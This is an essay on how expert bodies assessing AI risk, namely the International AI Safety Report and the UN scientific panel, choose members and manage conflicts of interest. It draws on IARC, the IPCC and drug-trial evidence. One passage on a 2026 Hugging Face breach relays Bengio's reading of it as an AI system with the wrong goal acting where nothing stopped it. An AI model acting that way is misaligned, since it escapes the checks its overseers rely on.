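These limits depend on a person's interests, not the sector they work in. When IARC (2018) recruited a group to revise its rules, it said it would apply the same test to people from industry, universities and campaign groups. This seems right for AI too. A university professor who owns shares in an AI developer has a conflict, while a programmer at a hospital software company may have none on biological weapons.

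IARC's exception for exposure would also work well for AI assessments. The closest equivalent to exposure is deployment, meaning who uses the system, for what, and with which permissions. An engineer from the developer could draft that part of an assessment, since nobody outside the company knows the deployment as well. But the number of users can affect how large a risk looks, so somebody without a stake should check the engineer's figures.

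### The Chair of the AI Safety Report

The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) set the procedures for the first edition and gave the Chair the final decision on its scope, its writers, and its content, including the wording. In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues say that the writing team "jointly had full discretion" under the Chair's leadership, and that the Chair has ultimate responsibility.

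This arrangement is quick. IARC announces its meetings about a year ahead, and an IPCC cycle takes several years, which would be too slow for a subject that changes every few months. No government can delay the AI Safety Report by refusing to agree to a sentence. But one person's judgement affects both who writes the text and what it says. Bengio has warned publicly for years that people could lose control of AI. A Chair with equally firm views in the other direction might have produced a noticeably different report from the same literature, and readers cannot tell how different.

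Several groups advise the Chair, but none can overrule him. The 2026 edition has 24 senior advisers, including Geoffrey Hinton, who has given similar warnings, and Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist who is much more sceptical. The advisers hold a real range of views, although under the original procedures the Chair picks them too. Governments choose the Expert Advisory Panel, whose members gave "technical feedback only".

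The 29 countries with a nominee on that panel in 2026 include China, India and every G7 member except the United States. The report still drew on American expertise, since its writers include people at Stanford, Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and the biggest American developers reviewed a draft. But the American government had no nominee to raise its objections while the text could still change, which probably makes it easier for Washington to ignore the report.

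None of the report's 33 listed writers names an AI developer as an employer. Instead, 18 companies from the industry commented on a draft, as did about 30 organisations that the report lists as civil society. One of those organisations is NASSCOM, the trade association of India's software industry. Five others, including the Carnegie Endowment and the AI safety group SaferAI, also had a staff member on the writing team, so their comments did not come entirely from outside. Neither fact is scandalous, but anyone judging the review should consider which organisations commented as well as how many.

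### Forty members from 2,600 applicants

The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) required an open call for members of the UN panel. The call ran for about five weeks in autumn 2025. According to the United Nations' *FAQ*, more than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied for the 40 places. The International Telecommunication Union, UNESCO and the UN's office for digital technology reviewed the candidates, and the Secretary-General then proposed 19 women and 21 men. No more than two members could share a nationality or an employer, and none could work for the UN.

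The General Assembly appointed the panel's members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel* reports that the United States called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate, and that Ukraine, which abstained, was worried about a possible conflict of interest involving an expert Russia had nominated. The Inquirer reports that the American delegate also complained about "the nontransparent way" in which the UN chose the members. The panel includes two Americans, Vipin Kumar and Martha Palmer.

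The complaint about transparency has some merit, even though a fuller explanation would probably not have changed the American vote. The UN listed its criteria, including expertise, geography and gender, but did not explain how the reviewers traded one off against another. The reviewers rejected 64 out of 65 applicants, so they must have turned down hundreds of qualified people, and they had a great deal of freedom in choosing whom to reject. A short report on the selection, like the one the IPCC's Bureau must give governments, would help.

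The United Nations' *Panel Members* lists five members who work for large companies that develop or sell AI: Joëlle Barral of Google DeepMind, Maximilian Nickel of Meta, Girmaw Abebe Tadesse of Microsoft, Silvio Savarese of Salesforce and Andrei Neznamov of the Russian bank Sberbank. Others, such as Román Orús of Multiverse Computing, have founded AI companies. Nobody on the list works for OpenAI or Anthropic. The limit of two members per employer stops one company from filling the panel with its employees, but it would allow 20 companies to have a member each.

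All 40 members are full authors. The resolution lets the panel set up working groups and consult outside experts informally, but it creates nothing like IARC's invited specialist. A company scientist with useful knowledge must therefore be either a full member or an outsider consulted informally. The Council on Foreign Relations article points out that the resolution also left open how the panel would get its rules of procedure, so the members may be able to add a role between these two. They could start by treating a member as an invited specialist whenever the panel discusses that member's employer.

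### Experts on the subject or experts on the method

IARC's working group members have generally published research on the agents under review, so they know the literature but may also have reputations to protect. *IARC Monographs*, a commentary by scientists from several related fields, reports that critics have blamed members' biases for classifications they consider wrong. IARC replies that, in its decades of experience, the overwhelming majority of members evaluate the evidence objectively. IARC chose these members itself, so its opinion of them is not very strong evidence.

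Its working rules are more reassuring. People who had no part in a study must write or review its summary and lead the discussion of it. The study's author can still be in the room to explain details such as why the control group was so small. Each working group also includes specialists in general methods, such as measuring exposure, who need not have worked on the chemical under review.

This problem is more pronounced in AI. People rarely spend ten years studying a danger they believe is imaginary, so a panel made up only of researchers on loss of control will lean towards taking that risk seriously before it reads any papers. People who build AI products for a living may lean the other way. Experts from neighbouring fields, such as aircraft safety or the design of medical trials, usually have less at stake in the answer.

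But they can also miss things. In a trial where untrained people attempt laboratory tasks with or without a chatbot, a virologist can judge whether the tasks require the skills an attacker would need, and a statistician who specializes in drug trials can judge whether enough people took part. Both might miss that the testers gave poor instructions, so the participants got much less out of the chatbot than a determined user would. Someone who works with these models every day would probably notice, but that person may well have worked for a developer or hope to.

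A panel can let people who know the models draft the description of the trial, and have its statistician or virologist lead the discussion and propose the conclusion. It needs more outsiders on questions such as loss of control, where no expert has a track record and reputations depend heavily on the answer. It can rely more on insiders for a narrow technical question, where someone can rerun the work and check the result. In both cases the outsiders will have to study current AI agents, because a person who last looked closely at them two years ago will be badly wrong about what they can do.

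### Seats for companies, campaigners and affected people

Developers know a lot that they have not published, and a panel without them may misunderstand how a system works. Companies may also accept a finding more readily if their own employees helped to reach it. But those employees could soften criticism of their company's products, and they may gain from judging a rival's model harshly. They also often can't reveal confidential results, so a panel can give them seats and still not get the information it wanted.

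Campaign groups often find problems first because people bring them complaints. But a mild conclusion would set back their cause and sometimes disappoint their donors. Seating one campaigner for every company scientist offsets their biases only if the two are equally well informed and equally persuasive. Even then, the panel may end up halfway between their positions, which could be wrong.

A panel has no reason to exclude affected people who have nothing to gain from a particular answer. A Tigrinya-speaking nurse who uses translation software at work, for example, could be an author if she also knows how to evaluate translations. As a witness, she can describe how the software fails and what patients do when it happens, but not how often it fails across a country, so the panel would be wrong to treat her experience as a survey.

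The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) proposed one council of companies and another of civil society groups to advise the UN's experts, and up to three experts with industry ties in each working group. The councils are a good idea because they would give interested parties a known place to speak. The limit of three is weaker protection, because in a working group of eight, three people could easily steer the draft, and even one could if the other seven knew little about the subject. IARC instead limits what people with such ties may do, which seems safer than limiting their number.

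A panel can also divide the roles by stage. The IPCC asks for people from stakeholder and user groups at the scoping meeting, which drafts a report's outline, but does not include them in its list of what author teams should reflect. The InterAcademy Partnership (2025), a network of science academies, gives urban planners and local governments as examples of such groups. An AI panel could likewise invite companies, campaigners and affected people to help decide which questions to ask. It could then call them as witnesses when it needs facts that only they have, and send them the draft to check for errors. Authors should be the people who would pass IARC's test on that particular question, wherever they work.

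### Are the two AI bodies independent of each other?

Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report and co-chairs the UN panel with the journalist and Nobel laureate Maria Ressa. Schölkopf and Ludermir, senior advisers to the report, are also members of the UN panel. Another member, Balaraman Ravindran, was India's nominee to the advisory panel for the report's 2025 edition. The UN's nominee for that edition was its technology envoy, Amandeep Gill, who now coordinates the UN panel's secretariat. The 2026 report lists the countries and organisations that nominated advisers, including India and the UN, but doesn't name the advisers.

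Some institutions are also involved in both the report and the UN's work. Mila, the Quebec institute that Bengio founded, supplied five members of the report's secretariat and describes itself as involved in the UN's work "at various levels". Australia's nominee to the 2026 report, Liming Zhu, is a research director at the national science agency CSIRO, according to the Australian government's *International AI safety report 2026* (2025). Qinghua Lu, who sits on the UN panel, is also a research director there.

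Bengio, Schölkopf, Ludermir and Ravindran are only four of the panel's 40 members. The other 36 include specialists in children's rights, physics and health care, who had little reason to copy anyone's views on AI. Gill's double role also matters less than it might, since the UN says the secretariat does not direct the scientific work. But a co-chair has far more influence than an ordinary member. Tech Policy Press' *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* claims that the panel's definition of AI reflects Bengio's concern with existential risk. The wording can't prove who was behind it, but a definition is a plausible way for one person's outlook to spread through a document.

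Invented rates like those for the independent evaluator can show what the overlap costs. If each body, working alone, would warn in 90% of the cases where a risk is real and 20% of those where it is not, the first warning takes a minister from even odds to 82%. Now let *c* be the chance that the second body simply carries over the first one's conclusion instead of judging afresh. When the second body agrees, the minister should multiply the odds by

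$$\frac{c + 0.9(1-c)}{c + 0.2(1-c)}$$

If *c* is 0, this comes to 4.5, and the minister's estimate rises from 82% to 95%. If *c* is one half, it comes to about 1.6, and the estimate rises only to 88%. If *c* is 1, the second report adds nothing.

The overlap between the two bodies makes their agreement weaker evidence, but it doesn't weaken the evidence from a disagreement. A body that merely copies can never disagree, so if the second body rejects the first one's warning, it must have made its own judgment. The odds then fall by a factor of 8 for any value of *c* below 1, and the minister's estimate drops from 82% to 36%. If the UN panel ever contradicts the AI Safety Report while Bengio leads both, governments should pay close attention.

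Nobody knows the real value of *c*, and it surely varies from one finding to the next. It should be lower where the second body looked at something new. For example, the UN panel's September 2026 brief dealt with the breach of Hugging Face's systems that summer. The breach happened months after the AI Safety Report came out, so the brief's evidence about it could not have come from the report. Bengio's interpretation of the breach was more familiar. In the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's announcement, he says that researchers had long expected trouble if an AI system had the wrong goal, enough skill to act on it and surroundings that did not stop it, and that the breach combined all three. A minister can treat the breach as new evidence, but should be slower to count Bengio's interpretation as a second opinion.

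The panel could lower *c* with fairly little effort by borrowing IARC's rule about studies. When a draft finding repeats one in the AI Safety Report, a member who did not work on that report would lead the discussion, and the panel would state in the text whether it had re-examined the evidence or was relying on the earlier assessment.

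## Declaring and managing conflicts of interest

IARC can keep a manufacturer's chemist away from the key parts of a Monograph only if it knows who pays the chemist. Most assessment bodies therefore ask their experts about their interests before the work begins, but they differ a good deal over which interests count and who can read the answers. The InterAcademy Partnership's *IAP Policy on Conflicts of Interest* justifies asking on the practical ground that allegations of conflict or bias can undermine a panel's report, however competent its members are.

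### How the IPCC handles a conflict

The IPCC's conflict of interest policy (2011), which governments last amended in 2024, defines a conflict of interest as any current professional, financial or other interest that could significantly impair an expert's objectivity or give anyone an unfair advantage. Experts must also declare circumstances that would lead a reasonable person to question their objectivity. Under the policy, a finding of conflict is not a judgement on anyone's character.

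An expert with a strongly held view is biased, but has a conflict of interest only if they stand to gain from it personally. For example, a hydrologist who is convinced that dams do more harm than good is biased, while one who owns shares in a dam builder has a conflict. The IPCC balances the first hydrologist by adding authors who think better of dams, and asks the second to sell the shares or step aside.

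The policy's wording doesn't clearly separate these two cases. The definition covers professional and "other" interests, but under the passage on bias, a conflict exists where someone could secure "a direct and material gain". Suppose a researcher has argued for 15 years that people will lose control of AI. If a panel agrees, the researcher will gain standing and may find the next grant easier to win. Standing isn't material and the grant isn't a direct result, so this looks like bias under the narrower wording and possibly a conflict under the broader one. An AI panel should decide in advance which wording to use, because many of the best-known candidates, on both sides of the debate, will be in this position.

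The IPCC considers only current interests when it assesses conflicts of interest. These include a pending job application but not the possibility of applying for a job someday. An interest that has ended doesn't count if it can't reasonably affect what the person does now.

Before IPCC lead authors can start work, they fill in a form about their employment, research funding, investments, patents, testimony and unpaid roles. The scientists who lead the relevant working group read the form, decide whether there is a conflict and, if there is, discuss with the author how to resolve it. The author might sell shares or recuse themselves from the discussions and decisions that the interest affects. Authors report changes to their interests every year. An author who disagrees with a ruling can ask a central committee to review it but must obey it in the meantime. The committee consists of the IPCC's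 elected leaders and two people with legal expertise from its parent organisations, and no member may judge their own case.

Sometimes an author with an unresolvable conflict of interest is also the only person with the relevant knowledge. For example, the only person who has measured methane leaks at a set of remote gas fields may still consult for the company that owns them. The committee can let this person stay if their contribution is unique and the conflict can be managed without harming the report. It must then publish the conflict and its reasons for letting them stay.

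Everything else on the forms stays confidential, and the secretariat destroys them five years after the assessment cycle ends. People probably answer more frankly about things like a relative's business because of this, but outsiders have to trust the IPCC's leaders to be strict with their own colleagues. The policy also doesn't cover contributing authors, even though some of them do much of the work.

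### What the public can see

IARC publishes more than the IPCC does. It sends each candidate a preliminary invitation with a declaration form, and makes the invitation official only after assessing the answers. IARC posts the names of likely members about two months before the meeting so that outsiders can report anything a candidate left out, according to its *Report of the Advisory Group to Recommend an Update to the Preamble* (2019). The rules IARC shares with WHO cover biases as well as interests, and require experts' interests to be read out to their fellow members at the start of the meeting.

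IARC then publishes the conflicts it considers pertinent and significant in its list of participants. IARC's *List of Participants* (2019), for a meeting about which agents to review next, says that the only observer worked for a consulting firm that had done research for the American Beverage Association. Such a disclosure takes seconds to read, but readers see only the conflicts that IARC judges pertinent.

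In March 2019, IARC's form covered jobs, research support and other financial interests. By September, it also covered non-financial interests, such as public statements on the subject of the meeting (IARC, 2019). The IPCC asks specifically about an expert's stated opinions only when the expert gives them as testimony on behalf of an organisation.

Tucker and colleagues found the most open arrangement at the European Medicines Agency, which evaluates drugs for the European Union and has a searchable database of individual members' declaration forms. The European Union (2025) also requires public declarations from the experts who will help it enforce the AI Act, its main law on AI. These experts must be independent of every company that provides AI systems, declare relevant circumstances of close family members, and update the form whenever something changes.

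In 2024 the UK government set a good principle for the International AI Safety Report when it wrote that the reports should be transparent about "the interests of those contributing to outputs". The 2025 edition and the second edition, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), both list contributors with their institutions. But the second edition's pages on contributors don't mention shares, grants or consulting, and its table of contents has no entry for declarations. Two of its 33 writers appear as "Independent", which doesn't show who has paid for their recent work. Nothing suggests that any of the writers has hidden an interest, but affiliations cover only some of the interests that the principle includes.

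| Body | What experts declare | What the public can see |
|---|---|---|
| IPCC | Current interests that are significant and relevant | Nothing, unless an author stays on despite an unresolved conflict |
| IARC | Financial and non-financial interests, including public positions | The conflicts that IARC considers pertinent and significant |
| European Medicines Agency | Interests, on an individual form | Each member's form, in a searchable database |
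| EU experts on the AI Act | Their own interests and relevant ones of close family | The declarations |
| International AI Safety Report | The 2024 principles set out no form | Names and affiliations |
| UN panel | All financial, professional and personal conflicts | Names and short biographies |

### The UN panel's promise and its donors

The UN General Assembly resolution that created the panel required candidates to disclose all their conflicts of interest when they were nominated, and it requires members to keep doing so. It does not specify who reads the disclosures or what should happen when someone has a conflict. The panel's membership page on the UN website gives a few lines of biography for each person but no declaration of interests.

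In its *Preliminary Report*, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI says it is independent because its members serve in a personal capacity and have each promised not to seek or accept instructions from any government or other source. The promise comes from the United Nations' *Regulations Governing the Status, Basic Rights and Duties of Officials* (2002), which also requires experts to swear to act "with the interests of the United Nations only in view".

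This promise would matter if a ministry pressed a member to soften the report's wording, but it does much less about conflicts of interest. A scientist who works for Google DeepMind knows which findings would embarrass the company without being told. The United Nations (2026) announced the report by describing the members as "independent of any government, company or institution", which is hard to reconcile with the panel's own list of members. It would have been more accurate to say that some members work for companies and have promised not to represent them.

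The panel's donors are the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a philanthropic fund financed by the founder of eBay. The report thanks them for financial and in-kind contributions but gives no amounts, so readers can't tell how much of the work the private fund paid for. Tucker and colleagues raised this a week after the report came out, saying that naming donors was not the same as managing their influence. They asked for the amounts and conditions of the contributions, a full declaration of interests from every member, and a standing committee that can order recusals. They also asked for a clear separation between the panel and its secretariat, and for donors to pay into a common pool so that no government's money goes to a particular product. They stressed that they had found no evidence of capture.

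The panel already meets the last request in part. The three people who help with editing and drafting answer to the panel on content and to the United Nations University only on administration. The critics also set a decent example by disclosing in their article that one of them, Virginia Dignum, served on the UN advisory body that proposed the panel. The editors disclose that their site has received money from the Omidyar Network.

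In September 2026, *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the UN had acknowledged "conflicts" of interest. Such ties could bias the panel in either direction. A donor who financed an AI company might want good news about it, or might have invested because they feared what less careful developers would do. The UN could make its acknowledgement more useful by following the IPCC's procedure for exceptions and stating which member has which conflict, which findings it affects, and why the member can still work on them.

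### An environmentalist's salary and an industry institute

Disputes about a weedkiller and a sweetener show how much depends on what a body has published before the accusations begin. Industry's defenders accused an expert in the weedkiller dispute of being too close to environmentalists, while campaigners accused experts in the sweetener dispute of being too close to industry.

In March 2015 IARC met to review five pesticides, including glyphosate, which it classified as probably carcinogenic. Christopher Portier, a retired director of a US health agency, attended as an invited specialist. IARC's *List of Participants* (2015) discloses that he received a part-time salary from the Environmental Defense Fund, an American campaign group. Portier (2016) described his role as "review only". According to the list, the sixteen working group members who attended made the evaluation without him.

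Soon after the meeting, Portier began working for law firms that represented people suing over glyphosate. Critics said this tainted the classification. His salary from the campaign group is a weak basis for that charge, because IARC knew about it and limited his role accordingly. The legal work is more troubling. Expecting a certain finding to create well-paid work for expert witnesses could affect what an expert says in the discussion. Nobody has shown that this happened here, and a body can hardly exclude people for jobs they haven't yet taken.

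In 2018, IARC's advisory group proposed a reasonable rule that would bar Working Group members from paid consulting on the topic, including work as expert witnesses, until IARC had published the final Monograph. This removes the most immediate temptation, but lawsuits can go on for years after publication. The group also worded the rule for members, so it wouldn't clearly have covered Portier. An AI panel could apply a ban to everyone who takes part in the discussion and extend it until a year after publication.

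The second dispute concerned JECFA, the committee that left the daily limit for aspartame unchanged in 2023. A month later the campaign group US Right to Know reported that at least six of the committee's 13 members had ties to the International Life Sciences Institute, a research organisation funded by food and drink companies. Coca-Cola had long been a member of the institute. WHO, which requires its experts to declare their interests, defended the committee members.

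The word "ties" covers very different relationships. The IPCC would not count it as an interest if a toxicologist had spoken at one of the institute's conferences nine years ago and paid their own train fare. It would count a current seat on one of the institute's committees, even an unpaid one, and a toxicologist who held such a seat should not have judged aspartame. Readers need the date, role and payment for each tie to tell these cases apart. IARC's list named Portier's employer and disclosed that he received a salary, so people could argue about whether the restriction was enough.

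WHO could also have asked the other seven members whether they would have reached the same conclusion on their own. If they had said yes, the six would have mattered much less, although the six might still have influenced them in discussion. IARC does something similar in advance by separating the evaluation from the discussion.

An expert body should check an alleged conflict of interest in the same way whoever reports it, however tempting it is to believe accusations that suit one's own side. Accusing experts is also a tactic. IARC says that stakeholders who wanted to undermine its credibility targeted it with an unprecedented number of "orchestrated actions". Even so, the complaints about Portier's legal work may still be accurate, as may the list of ties compiled by a campaign group that dislikes aspartame.

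IARC has been fairly even-handed in handling conflicts of interest. When IARC (2018) recruited the group that revised its rules, it made a former expert witness for plaintiffs an invited specialist rather than a full member. It allowed someone who got less than 1% of their research support from an advocacy group to remain a full member. The participant list for its glyphosate meeting also included as a full member a US Environmental Protection Agency scientist, who in the end couldn't attend. He had received travel support, averaging less than $2,000 a year, for meetings sponsored by an industry association and an industry-funded nonprofit. These cases suggest that IARC restricts people for substantial interests on either side and only reports small ones.

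### Does disclosure work?

*The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) tested the hope that people who know about an expert's interest will discount the expert's advice by about the right amount. Some participants guessed the value of the coins in a jar that they saw only briefly and from a distance. Advisers who had examined the jar up close sent them suggestions. The researchers varied how the advisers were paid and whether the guessers knew.

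| What the adviser earned more for | Did the guesser know? | Average suggestion | Average guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| An accurate guess | Yes | about $16 | about $14 |
| A high guess | No | about $20 | about $17 |
| A high guess | Yes | about $24 | about $18 |

Disclosure made the advice worse. Advisers with a conflict raised their suggestions by another $4 when the guessers knew about the conflict. The guessers discounted the advice more heavily, but not enough to offset the increase, so their guesses still rose by about a dollar. They also earned less than guessers who hadn't been told. The researchers suggest that some advisers exaggerated to make up for the discount they expected. Others may have felt that guessers who had been warned could look after themselves.

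The advisers in this game were strangers who could inflate a number freely and faced no consequences for exaggerating. Members of an assessment panel have to cite something, and they have reputations to protect and colleagues who can check the evidence. Still, the result is a good reason to worry about a body that collects declarations and then lets everyone carry on as before, because members may feel that they have done their duty by filling in the form.

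Experts don't clearly adjust for conflicts of interest better than the guessers did. *A Randomized Study of How Physicians Interpret Research Funding Disclosures* (Kesselheim, Robertson and colleagues, 2012) found that doctors reading summaries of trials of invented drugs trusted a trial less if they were told a drug company had paid for it, and that they marked down rigorous trials as well as sloppy ones. *Effect of Revealing Authors' Conflicts of Interests in Peer Review* (John, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2019) reported an experiment at a medical journal in which reviewers rated manuscripts about the same whether or not they saw the authors' declarations. Since the doctors discounted too crudely and the reviewers hardly discounted at all, a panel shouldn't count on its members or readers to get the adjustment right.

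Disclosure does seem to help at an earlier stage. In *Nothing to Declare*, Sah and Loewenstein (2014) let advisers choose whether to accept a conflict, and those who would have to disclose it were more likely to turn it down. This favours asking for declarations well before anyone is appointed, and announcing then that the panel will publish them. A professor who hopes to join the panel next year might then decline a consulting contract this year. Taken together, the experiments support publication mainly because it affects which interests people take on and lets outsiders catch omissions. They give much less support to the idea that declaring a conflict resolves it.

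### Interests that are common in AI

The IPCC's form would catch most financial interests in AI, but some of them need closer questions than climate science does.

Shares are the clearest conflict of interest. Many current and former employees of AI developers hold shares or options in a private company, which they may be unable to sell freely. A scientist who left a developer three years ago but still holds its shares has a current interest. A former employee may also have signed a promise not to criticise the company, which matters at least as much as shares on a panel that has to judge the company's tests.

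The IPCC lets experts leave broadly diversified funds that they don't control, including pension funds, out of their disclosures. This exemption makes sense for funds that track the whole stock market, even though they can give an expert a substantial stake in AI. Suppose an expert has $300,000 in such a fund, and companies that develop AI or sell the chips for it make up 20% of the fund. The expert then has $60,000 invested in AI, more than many people who own a few shares directly. But a large share of the other candidates will have similar exposure, and nobody can change the value of a whole-market fund much with one paragraph in a report. The exemption shouldn't cover a fund that invests only in technology companies.

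The IPCC's rule also gives too little weight to future jobs. AI developers hire many academics and can pay them several times a university salary. A young professor who has no application pending may still prefer not to annoy the companies most likely to hire them. A panel can't stop its members from hoping for such a job, but it can ask about any job discussions in the past year and require members to wait some months after a report before joining a company that the report assesses.

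University researchers often depend on developers for free computing power or special access to a model. These gifts are easy to overlook because no money changes hands. If a laboratory uses $400,000 worth of computing a year and a developer provides $100,000 of it as credits, the developer could halt a quarter of the laboratory's computing by not renewing them. Access to an unreleased model may have no market price, yet a doctoral student's thesis can depend on it. The declaration form should therefore have experts state what they would lose if the developer withdrew its help.

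Like developer funding, philanthropic money can create dependence, but in the other direction. Some foundations give grants because they believe advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, and a researcher whose salary comes from such a grant has reason to avoid concluding that the danger is small. IARC treated Portier's salary from a campaign group as a reason to restrict his role, and the same logic applies here. A grant is much less of a problem if it comes from a foundation with broad interests that would pay for the work whatever the findings. A panel should consider whether the funder has a stated position on the claim and how easily the researcher could replace the money.

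Public commitments should usually be classed as bias. People who have signed an open letter or announced a probability of disaster may find it embarrassing to change their minds, whether they predicted disaster or dismissed the idea. A panel that excluded them all would lose many of the people who have thought hardest about the question.

Bengio is a useful example because he leads both AI bodies. His warnings about loss of control reflect a strongly held view, a bias the IPCC would handle by balancing him with people who disagree. He also has a professional interest as co-president of LawZero, a nonprofit that works on safer AI systems. A reviewer would want to know who funds LawZero and whether a finding that the risk is small would make its next grant harder to raise. It might make no noticeable difference, in which case only the bias would remain. Either way, publishing the answer would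 serve him better than leaving people to speculate.

National loyalty is the hardest interest to declare on a form. According to the Inquirer, the American delegate explained her country's opposition to the UN panel by saying it would not cede authority to bodies that "may be influenced by authoritarian regimes". But panel members have links to several kinds of government. Andrei Neznamov chairs Russia's national commission on AI ethics, and Yutaka Matsuo chairs an expert committee on AI strategy under Japan's Cabinet Office. Japan is also one of the panel's donors. Neither post shows that its holder would distort a finding, and nationality alone shows even less. The form can ask about official posts and state funding, while the people who select the panel can consider nationality when balancing its membership. The IPCC also has a sensible rule that authors should avoid approving text on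 behalf of a government if they helped to write it.

### Choosing a remedy

The European Union's experts on the AI Act must have no ties to AI providers, and the Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL) opposes any weaker rule. ICCL's *The hazard of industry influence on the independent scientific panel* argues that AI companies have spent years funding think tanks and universities to influence regulators indirectly, so the European Commission can't realistically manage conflicts one by one. ICCL also warns that companies could get the Commission's decisions overturned in court if the panel didn't look impartial.

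The argument about courts is strong for a panel that helps enforce a law, but weaker for a body such as the UN panel, which can't fine anyone or ban a product. The argument about funding could even count against total exclusion. If companies have funded much of the field, banning everyone who has ever taken their money would leave few people who understand the newest systems, and those few might depend on foundations with strong views of their own. Exclusion works best for large, direct interests, such as a job at the company whose tests the panel is reviewing.

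Restricted roles suit people with conflicts whose knowledge the panel needs. The restrictions cause little difficulty on a big panel. If five of 40 members sit out a finding, the other 35 can make it. If three of the eight members of a working group are conflicted, only five remain, and the panel may need to bring in somebody from outside the group. A member from Microsoft should usually sit out findings on a rival's safeguards as well as Microsoft's own, but may have no conflict on whether satellite images can help farmers predict drought.

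Balancing members' views is the right way to handle bias, but it works poorly for conflicts of interest. To learn candidates' views, a panel could ask each of them to write down how likely they think the claim is to be true, then choose people whose answers differ. Publishing the answers at once might make members defend them out of pride, so it would be better to keep them sealed until the report is out. Readers could then see how far members' views had moved.

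All of these measures require disclosure. Without declarations, nobody knows whom to exclude or restrict, and unless the declarations are public, outsiders cannot tell whether the panel was consistent.

### A form with thresholds

The IPCC asks for disclosure of interests that are "significant and relevant" and leaves readers to judge what those words mean. That suits a body with experienced staff and plenty of time. A new panel needs numerical thresholds, or it will treat two members with the same shareholding differently. IAMC, a consortium of research groups that model climate and energy policy, lists every source of funding above €30,000, and IARC reported travel support of less than $2,000 a year. No experiment has found the level at which money starts to affect judgement, so any threshold is partly arbitrary. The following thresholds would be a workable start.

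| Interest | Declare it if | Take no part in writing or judging the related finding if |
|---|---|---|
| Shares or options in an AI developer or its main suppliers | You hold any | They are worth more than $10,000 and you don't sell them first |
| Investment funds | The fund specialises in technology | You hold more than $50,000 in it |
| Salary or consulting from an interested party | You received any in the past three years | It is current or ended less than a year ago |
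| Job talks with an interested party | You held any in the past year | They are still going on |
| Research grants from an interested party | They exceeded $2,000 in any of the past three years | They currently provide more than 10% of your research budget |
| Free computing or special access to a model | It was worth more than $2,000 in any of the past three years, or has no market price | Your main project would stop without it |
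| Paid legal work or testimony on the subject | You did any in the past three years | It is current or ended less than a year ago |
| Agreements that limit what you can say about a company | You have signed any that still apply | The finding concerns that company |
| Official posts and state funding | You hold any | The finding concerns that government's own conduct |
| Public positions on the claim | You have signed a letter, testified or published a forecast | Never for this reason alone |

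Foundations with a stated position on the claim count as interested parties here. The declaration form should ask the same questions about a spouse or partner, but the panel could publish those answers without names or exact amounts.

A professor with a research budget of $800,000, of which $60,000 (7.5%) comes from a developer, declares the grant and can write about the developer's tests. If the grant grows to $100,000 (12.5%), she can still explain the tests to her colleagues, but someone else drafts and judges the finding. This rule is blunt, and a panel should let her argue that the money pays for an unrelated project. Under the same form, Portier would have had to stay out of the glyphosate evaluation because of his salary, as he did. A JECFA member with a current paid role at an industry institute would have had to stay out of the aspartame evaluation.

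Someone other than the panel's leaders should rule on conflicts of interest. The IPCC's committee for this consists mostly of its own elected leaders, but 40 panel members who work closely together will find it awkward to rule on their own co-chairs. Three outsiders would be enough, for example a retired judge, a research ethics officer and a scientist from a field with no stake in AI. They would publish each ruling with a sentence of explanation. They would also print the relevant interests beside each affected chapter, since few readers of a chapter on biological weapons will look up its contributors in a separate database.

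## Using evidence produced by interested parties

A panel whose members have no conflicts of interest may still spend most of its time reading studies that companies paid for. Declarations and recusals don't address this problem, so the panel also needs rules on what evidence it will accept from interested parties and how much it will rely on that evidence.

### How funding affects findings

The best evidence on how company money affects research comes from medicine. *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science* reports that researchers have compared company-funded trials with other trials for about 25 years. This is possible because most trial reports name their funders and trials in the same area are often similar enough to combine. In 2017 Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews of medical research, pooled 75 of these comparisons, covering more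 than 8,000 trials, and got results much like those of earlier reviews. One of those was the previous version of Cochrane's review, which covered 48 papers. It found that company-sponsored studies of drugs and devices were more likely to report that the product worked and less likely to find harms, according to *How Basic Scientists Help the Pharmaceutical Industry Market Drugs*.

*Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* gives an idea of how large the effect can be. Of 303 trials that companies alone had funded, 279 (92%) favoured the sponsor's product. Where companies had shared the cost with others, 85 of 106 trials (80%) did so. The odds of a favourable result were therefore about 2.9 times as high when companies paid for everything:

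$$\frac{279/24}{85/21} \approx 2.9$$

The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 5.4, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance, but its size is uncertain. Both groups received some company funding, so these figures can't show how often fully independent trials favour a product.

They also don't show why the gap exists. Companies may fund trials mainly of their better drugs, which would be harmless. They may also compare a new drug with a weak rival, which a careful reader can spot, or leave bad results unpublished, which no reader of the published trials can spot. Access to the data would help to separate these explanations, but only 5 of the 409 trials had made their data available. The rest gave no access or offered some other route.

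Tests of AI systems vary much more in design than drug trials do, so a panel shouldn't apply the drug-trial figure of 2.9 to them. AI developers benefit commercially from high scores on tests of useful skills and low scores on tests of danger, so a panel should expect both kinds of result to be somewhat flattering.

### Two agencies and one weedkiller

The American company Monsanto launched the glyphosate-based weedkiller Roundup in 1974. In March 2015 IARC classified glyphosate as probably carcinogenic. Later that year the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) concluded that it was unlikely to pose a cancer hazard to people.

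| | IARC | EFSA |
|---|---|---|
| Studies of people | Limited evidence of a link with non-Hodgkin lymphoma, a cancer of the immune system | Very limited evidence |
| Animal studies | Sufficient evidence | No evidence in rats or mice, with one expert dissenting |
| How it might cause cancer | Strong evidence that it damages DNA and causes oxidative stress, a kind of chemical damage to cells | Some oxidative stress, but no damage to DNA |
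| Unpublished company studies | Excluded | Included |

The obvious explanation seems to be the difference in evidence shown in the last row. IARC considers only evidence that is publicly available in enough detail for other scientists to evaluate, while EFSA also had confidential company reports. These included three studies of mice and two of rats that IARC's working group had not used.

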